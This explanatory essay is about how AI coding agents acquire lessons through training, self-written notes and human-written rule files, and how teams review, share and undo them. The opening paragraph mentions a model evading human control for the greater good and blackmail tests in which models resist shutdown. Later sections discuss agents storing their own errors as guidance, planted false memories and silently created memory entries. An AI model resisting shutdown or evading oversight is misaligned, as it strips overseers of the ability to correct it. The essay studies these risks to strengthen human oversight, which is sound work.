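Training a model in values has a possible drawback that training it to obey doesn't. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports a worry that a model with long-term goals of its own could decide to evade human control for the greater good. A model that only follows the day's instructions would have less reason to. In the blackmail tests, which give the model a goal and a reason to resist shutdown, training in values made it resist less. But these tests can't show what a more capable model would do in a situation nobody has thought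 to test.

### An outside constitution and the model's own reflections

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, combine imposed and self-written text in one procedure. They gave three small open models 11 different characters, among them humorous, loving and deliberately malicious ones. The training has three stages:

1. People write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
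2. A larger model answers questions in that character, and the small model learns to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on all of them.

To test how robust each character was, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A separate program then tried to identify the character from the answer. Characters that came only from a system prompt often disappeared, and the model went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained characters were the most robust on average. Characters created by directly adjusting the model's internal activity were also robust for two of the models, but unreliable for the third and sometimes incoherent.

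A second test measured what the reflections added. The trained model had to continue a conversation that began with an answer from the original, untrained model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and reach 1 when the program identifies every character correctly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
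| Larger model's answers, then own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The reflections clearly helped the model, but not necessarily because it wrote them. They also gave it more training, and its conversations with itself, which ran to ten turns, were useful practice for a test about continuing a conversation. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the source of the reflections. The obvious comparison would be to train one model on another's reflections about the same character.

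Robustness is an advantage only if the trained character is good. The malicious character was trained by the same method, and a user can't get such a model to drop it just by asking for its real self. A mistaken lesson in a system prompt is easier to override than one trained into the weights.

### Whether the model's own words matter more here

The case for using a model's own words is stronger in one respect for training than for stored notes. Ownership helps a stored note only if the model recognizes the note as its own and treats it as more important. In training, the model's own text changes the weights less whether or not the model recognizes it, because the model already assigned it a high probability, which researchers can measure.

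However, the advantage is only that the model keeps more of its other abilities, not that it learns the lesson better. Llama 3.1 8B learned to follow instructions better from the larger model's text than from reinforcement learning, although it forgot much more. The advantage also applies only to text that the current model would write, so a lesson the agent wrote last year, or before a model upgrade, may no longer have it.

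Anthropic's experiments suggest that a lesson's content matters more than who wrote it. Claude wrote the advice to users in its own words, then revised each answer against the relevant part of the constitution. Without that revision, training left the rate of unethical actions at 19 percent, close to where it had started. Anthropic published the constitution, although its listed authors include several Claude models.

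Training on such a text also doesn't make the model treat it entirely as its own. After training on documents about the constitution, models still answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered the two questions differently.

A team that can train its model can combine the two approaches by teaching the developer's rule through sessions the model writes itself. It can put the rule about host names in the context, have the current model work through many migrations, keep the sessions in which it checked correctly, and train on them with the rule removed. As with stored memories, some of the sessions should be approved migrations in which the model checked and went ahead.

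## Who may write, review and undo an agent's lessons

Training the rule about host names into a model makes the rule hard to lose and, for the same reason, hard to take back. Written lessons involve a milder version of this trade-off, which affects how well the people responsible for an agent can steer it, that is, choose a behavior, see whether it holds, and reverse it.

An agent can behave well without anyone steering it. If it learns to check host names from its own notes, and no person reads them, the database is safer, but nobody chose the check or will notice if the agent drops it in a later note. Conversely, a team that adds a rule to the policy file but never reads a transcript has chosen a behavior without finding out whether the agent adopted it.

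A lesson that spreads to more places is likely to last longer but is harder to undo. Suppose the lesson about the orders table exists in five places: the original note, a summary, a skill and two colleagues' notes. If each copy has a 30 percent chance (an invented figure, like the others here) of disappearing within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 99.8 percent (1 − 0.3⁵), compared with 70 percent for a single copy. But if the lesson turns out to be wrong and a search finds each copy 90 percent of the time, the team will find all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

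A rule in one version-controlled file largely avoids this conflict. It lasts because every session loads it, and a person can remove it with one edit. Notes that the agent wrote under the rule may still preserve some of its effects after it is removed, as they did when Tallam restored an agent's original self-description.

### The case for letting agents write

The argument for self-written lessons has four premises:

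1. Agents see failures that no person sees, because nobody reads most of their sessions.
2. At the moment of failure, an agent has details that a person writing a rule later would have to reconstruct.
3. People who write rules in advance can't foresee every situation.
4. An agent can usually tell what went wrong, so its lessons do more good than harm.

After the accident, the developer sees only that the orders table is gone. The agent's context also contains the setting that the address came from and every command the agent ran, so it shows which check the agent skipped. This is an argument for letting the agent write the lesson. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the agent more control over its memory than most designs do. Its prompt makes the agent the owner of that memory and lets it choose the content, the scope, how to retrieve notes and when to stop revising them. The same agent reviews the whole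 memory before an update takes effect. The prompt sets a few limits, such as a ban on recording a failed attempt as a verified success.

The weak point is the claim that agents can usually tell what went wrong. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that forbids paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and retry, so a later session may attempt the forbidden payment again. The paper calls this the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error, endorses it in reflection, and stores it as guidance.

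One proposal is to separate the writer of a lesson from its judges. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model, which hasn't attempted the task, compares the four records and proposes lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and only lessons that both approve enter memory. In their survey, Ding and colleagues cite this separation as a remedy for a general weakness of reflection methods, which readily update memory but seldom check whether a new lesson is true.

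Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others. People judged whether each lesson endorsed an error, without knowing which method had produced it. The lessons came from retail customer service tasks that at least one agent had failed, so error rates would probably be lower across all tasks. The last column shows the average success rate in retail, airline and telecom tasks when an agent used the lessons.

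| How the lessons were made | Lessons that endorse an error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% |
| One attempt, and the same model writes the lesson | 22% | 77.7% |
| One attempt, with ReasoningBank's method for extracting lessons | 16% | 79.0% |
| Four attempts by one model, which compares them | 11% | 82.3% |
| Four attempts by two models, with a separate writer and two judges | 5% | 86.6% |

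The error rate had already halved before anyone separated the writer from the judges, so better extraction and more attempts also help. The last step also introduced different models, so its effect is hard to attribute to any one change. In the main test, the agents repeated the tasks that the lessons came from, but Zhu and colleagues also found gains on new tasks in the same fields.

Another test isolated the effect of the judging by applying different approval rules to the same proposed lessons. Out of every 100 lessons, about 80 were correct. The two judges together approved 68, of which only two or three were wrong. They rejected about 18 wrong lessons and 14 correct ones. Ignoring the resources it uses, the review is worthwhile if a wrong lesson does at least about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good (14.4 / 17.6 ≈ 0.82).

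A second judge was useful because the two models made different mistakes. Alone, one rejected 60 percent of the wrong lessons and the other 68 percent. Together they rejected 88 percent, close to the 87 percent expected if their mistakes were independent (1 − 0.40 × 0.32). Two copies of one model would probably miss more of the same wrong lessons.

The self-confirmation trap is therefore a good reason not to let an agent put its own lessons into effect. It is a weaker reason to stop the agent from writing them, since the agent may be the only one that saw the failure and has the details.

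### The case for rules from outside

The case for leaving the writing to people also has four premises:

1. People can read a rule before it takes effect and find it again later.
2. Many agents can load the same rule, so one correction reaches all of them.
3. A rule has an author who can explain it and answer for its results.
4. These advantages outweigh what the author doesn't know about the agent's work.

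Sharing matters most for rare, serious mistakes. If 30 developers each run an agent with private notes, a lesson from one agent deleting a table protects only that agent's developer, and the other 29 agents could each make the same mistake. Accountability matters too. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries in real memory stores, which found that the system had created 96 percent of them silently, without the user's authorization. Nobody chose those entries, so no one in particular would know why they exist or whether they can be deleted.

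However, a reviewer can read a rule and still fail to predict its effects. The career chatbot's rule about decisions looked sensible until a trial tested it, and GPT-5.4, standing in for a human reviewer, did no better than chance at picking the more effective of two skills. People may do better than the model, but someone who approves forty drafts a week after a quick reading is only nominally accountable for them. Sharing rules also spreads mistakes, because a bad rule in a common file misleads all 30 agents at once.

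This objection leaves the case for human authority mostly intact, but it undermines approving a rule only by reading it. The person also needs to see how the agent behaves when it has the rule. A team can divide the work between agents and people, since the case for agents rests on what they know and the case for people on their ability to oversee a rule and answer for it.

### How current products divide the work

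Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex store imposed rules separately from generated notes. The table draws on Anthropic's current manual and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and *Memories*.

| Text | Who writes it | What loads at the start | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in Claude Code | People, sometimes from a draft by Claude | Each file in or above the working folder, in full up to 4 MiB | Personal and project files, but usually not an organization's managed file |
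| Automatic memory in Claude Code | Claude | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index | Any note, and whether the feature is on |
| AGENTS.md in Codex | People | Personal and project files, up to 32 KiB in total by default | Any of these files, or a temporary override |
| Memories in Codex | Codex, in the background | Existing memories, if the user allows it | Whether Codex creates and uses them, even for a single conversation |

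OpenAI and Anthropic both direct people to put important rules in human-written files. OpenAI describes memories as a helpful layer for recall and tells teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other documentation. Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md for guiding Claude's behavior, and settings or hooks for anything that must be blocked.

Claude Code and Codex differ more in how they handle generated notes. Claude Code's memory is normally on by default, and users can open, edit or delete any note. Codex's memories are off by default. Users can inspect them, but OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits as the main way to control them. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while before it extracts memories, and users can choose a different model for the extraction. The model that did the work would then not be the one writing the lesson, but there would still be no added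 judge to review it.

Claude Code's automatic notes now cover less of the agent's own experience than the name might suggest. The four kinds are facts about the user, the user's corrections and confirmations, project decisions, and places to find outside information. An older version of the manual also listed debugging insights, but according to the current one, Claude skips debugging fixes and anything else it can work out from the code. The lesson about the orders table would fit best among the user's corrections, so the developer would have to correct the agent first.

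The loading rules can also weaken steering in ways that are easy to miss. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly, but by default only if the project has no CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md. If a team keeps its migration rule in AGENTS.md and one developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md for personal preferences, that developer's agent stops loading the team's rule. Codex loads the most specific files last, so it leaves them out when the combined files reach the size limit.

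GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, has more responsibility but must cite evidence. In the design GitHub (2026) describes, an agent stores a fact with a reason and references to the lines of code that support it. A later agent gets the project's most recent memories and is prompted to check the cited lines before using a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If the memory is still right and useful, the agent should store it again with a new date.

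GitHub tested this by planting false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent references. The agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories. In a comparison among real users, developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. This comparison shows that memory helped, but not how much of the benefit came from checking the references.

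Copilot also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, and the timer may restart when an agent validates and uses the memory. Like other rules that delete unused notes, this one can delete lessons about rare accidents. If migrations happen at random, once every 60 days on average, there is a 63 percent chance that none happens in the 28 days after the accident (e^(−28/60) ≈ 0.63).

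Switching off a memory feature also does not necessarily delete what it stored. In May 2026, GitHub introduced a switch that lets administrators disable Copilot's memory for a project. Agents then stop reading and storing facts about the project, but the existing facts remain (GitHub, 2026).

Ding and colleagues also compared the public documentation of several assistants and found that users can usually edit or disable memory but can rarely see what a memory was derived from or which actions it influenced. Copilot's references to code and the supporting evidence that Codex stores with its memories partly show where a memory came from, but users still have little information about what an agent did because of it.

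### From a proposal to an approved rule

A mixed design uses the agent's knowledge of the failure while leaving the decision to a person. It has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a lesson and saves it in a waiting folder that no session loads.
2. A different model checks the proposal against the session record, and a program tests it where possible.
3. A person responsible for the affected work approves, changes or rejects it.
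4. The team adds the approved text to the policy file, with a record of its origin and an expiry date.
5. When that date arrives, someone renews, revises or removes the rule.

A developer can build the waiting folder for new lessons with Anthropic's memory tool. According to Anthropic's guide, the model only requests changes to its memory, and the developer's application carries them out. The application can therefore hold each new lesson in the folder until someone has reviewed it.

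In the database example, the agent might first propose "TEST_DB_URL points to the live database, so don't use it for migrations." It should attach the relevant part of the transcript, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the agent's notes. The checking model confirms the fact but comments that the lesson will be false once the team corrects the setting. It returns the proposal to the agent with this comment instead of rewriting the lesson, because otherwise it would have to judge its own words.

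The agent's second proposal is the broader host-name rule, which would require the agent to print the host name before changing or deleting any stored data and to continue on a listed live host only with an approved change.

A program now runs the agent with this rule in two copies of the project. One has another misleading setting, and the other has an approved migration that the agent should carry out. Suppose the agent acts correctly in all 20 runs in each copy. That is encouraging, but 20 runs could miss a failure rate of 10 percent. For a rule that protects customer data, the team should run more tests and use a hook to block unapproved changes to the live database.

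The lead developer then reads the proposal and the test results. The developer knows that the company added a live server last week, notices that it isn't on the list of live hosts, and adds it before approving the rule. Neither the agent nor the checking model could have found this omission in the transcript. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Proposed by the agent after the orders table accident, with part of the transcript |
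| Evidence | Checked by a second model, then tested 20 times in each of two situations |
| Approved by | The lead developer, who also updated the list of live hosts |
| Expiry date | Six months after approval |
| If nobody reviews it by then | The rule stays in force and the lead developer gets a reminder |

In Claude Code, the team can keep this record beside the rule as an HTML comment, the format web pages use for notes to their maintainers. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code removes such comments when it loads a CLAUDE.md file, so the rule's history stays visible to people without using up the agent's context. The rules that Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's team wrote from review comments had a similar record of their origin.

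An agent's permissions should lapse automatically on their expiry date, but its restrictions should not. If a permission to skip backups lapses, the worst likely result is an unnecessary backup, whereas the database loses its protection if the host name rule lapses while everyone is on vacation.

An agent could repeat its mistake before anyone approves the lesson it proposed, so the harness might let the agent follow the lesson immediately if it only makes the agent stop and ask. The agent should wait for approval before following a lesson that removes a check.

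Requiring human approval for every lesson would create a bottleneck. At five minutes each, 20 proposals a day would take a person more than an hour and a half to review. A team can let the agent manage notes about build commands or file locations, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. It can require approval for lessons that affect other people's agents, allow new kinds of action, or concern irreversible damage.

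### Undoing a lesson and its effects

A team also needs a way to undo lessons that passed every check but turned out to be wrong. Researchers have studied this relatively little. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and recorded which stage or stages of memory each one dealt with.

| What the work deals with | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
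| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Validating it | 87 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back decisions based on it | 27 |

The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but most of its search rounds specifically targeted neglected topics such as authority, deletion and recovery. Even so, none of the 435 works reported how often an agent recovered after its memory had been corrupted, or what resources the recovery took.

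Ding and colleagues call validation the missing gate. Many memory systems treat whatever the agent writes as ready for use because they have no separate status for lessons awaiting review, which the waiting folder provides.

Deleting an entry doesn't always remove the fact it contained, which can survive in summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared notes and skills. Some systems "forget" old entries by making them less likely to come up in a search, so the right query can still find them. A more thorough method withdraws everything derived from a deleted entry and restores only what passes validation again. This works only if the system has recorded which texts came from which, and a summary that merges ten notes without naming them loses that information.

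Keeping the ability to undo changes can also conflict with erasing information. To restore last month's rules, a team needs a copy of them. But if a customer asks the company to erase personal details that an agent put in a note, keeping every old version of that note fails to honor the request. Ding and colleagues point out that such details can't be deleted from a log designed so that nobody can alter it. A team can reduce the problem by keeping personal details out of lessons, which seldom need them.

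Removing a lesson also doesn't repair what the agent has done. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), agents that had followed a wrong memory often went back to the actions they would have taken without it, but they still failed many of the tasks because they had already submitted the wrong form or closed the wrong window.

Ding and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of rollback: restoring a stored fact, reversing the completed steps of an unfinished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Their count of 27 combines all three, and work on outside effects is rarer still. Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new damage. If that state predates a payment, the agent may send the payment again, so the harness needs a permanent record of actions that can't be repeated safely.

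One proposed test for agents that learn is demanding. When an earlier update makes an agent's behavior worse, people must be able to identify that update, stop it from influencing the agent, and reverse it along with everything derived from it. By this standard, a rising average score doesn't show that the learning is under control.

Suppose the lead developer's list of live hosts contains a typing error, and the agent has been treating one live server as a test server for three weeks. Correcting the list takes a minute, but finding every session in which the agent relied on it is harder. Claude Code can log which instruction files each session loads, and when. The team can compare that log with the version history of the rule and the list to narrow the search to particular sessions. They can then check what the agent changed on that server, restore lost data from backups, and review the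 notes the agent wrote in those sessions.
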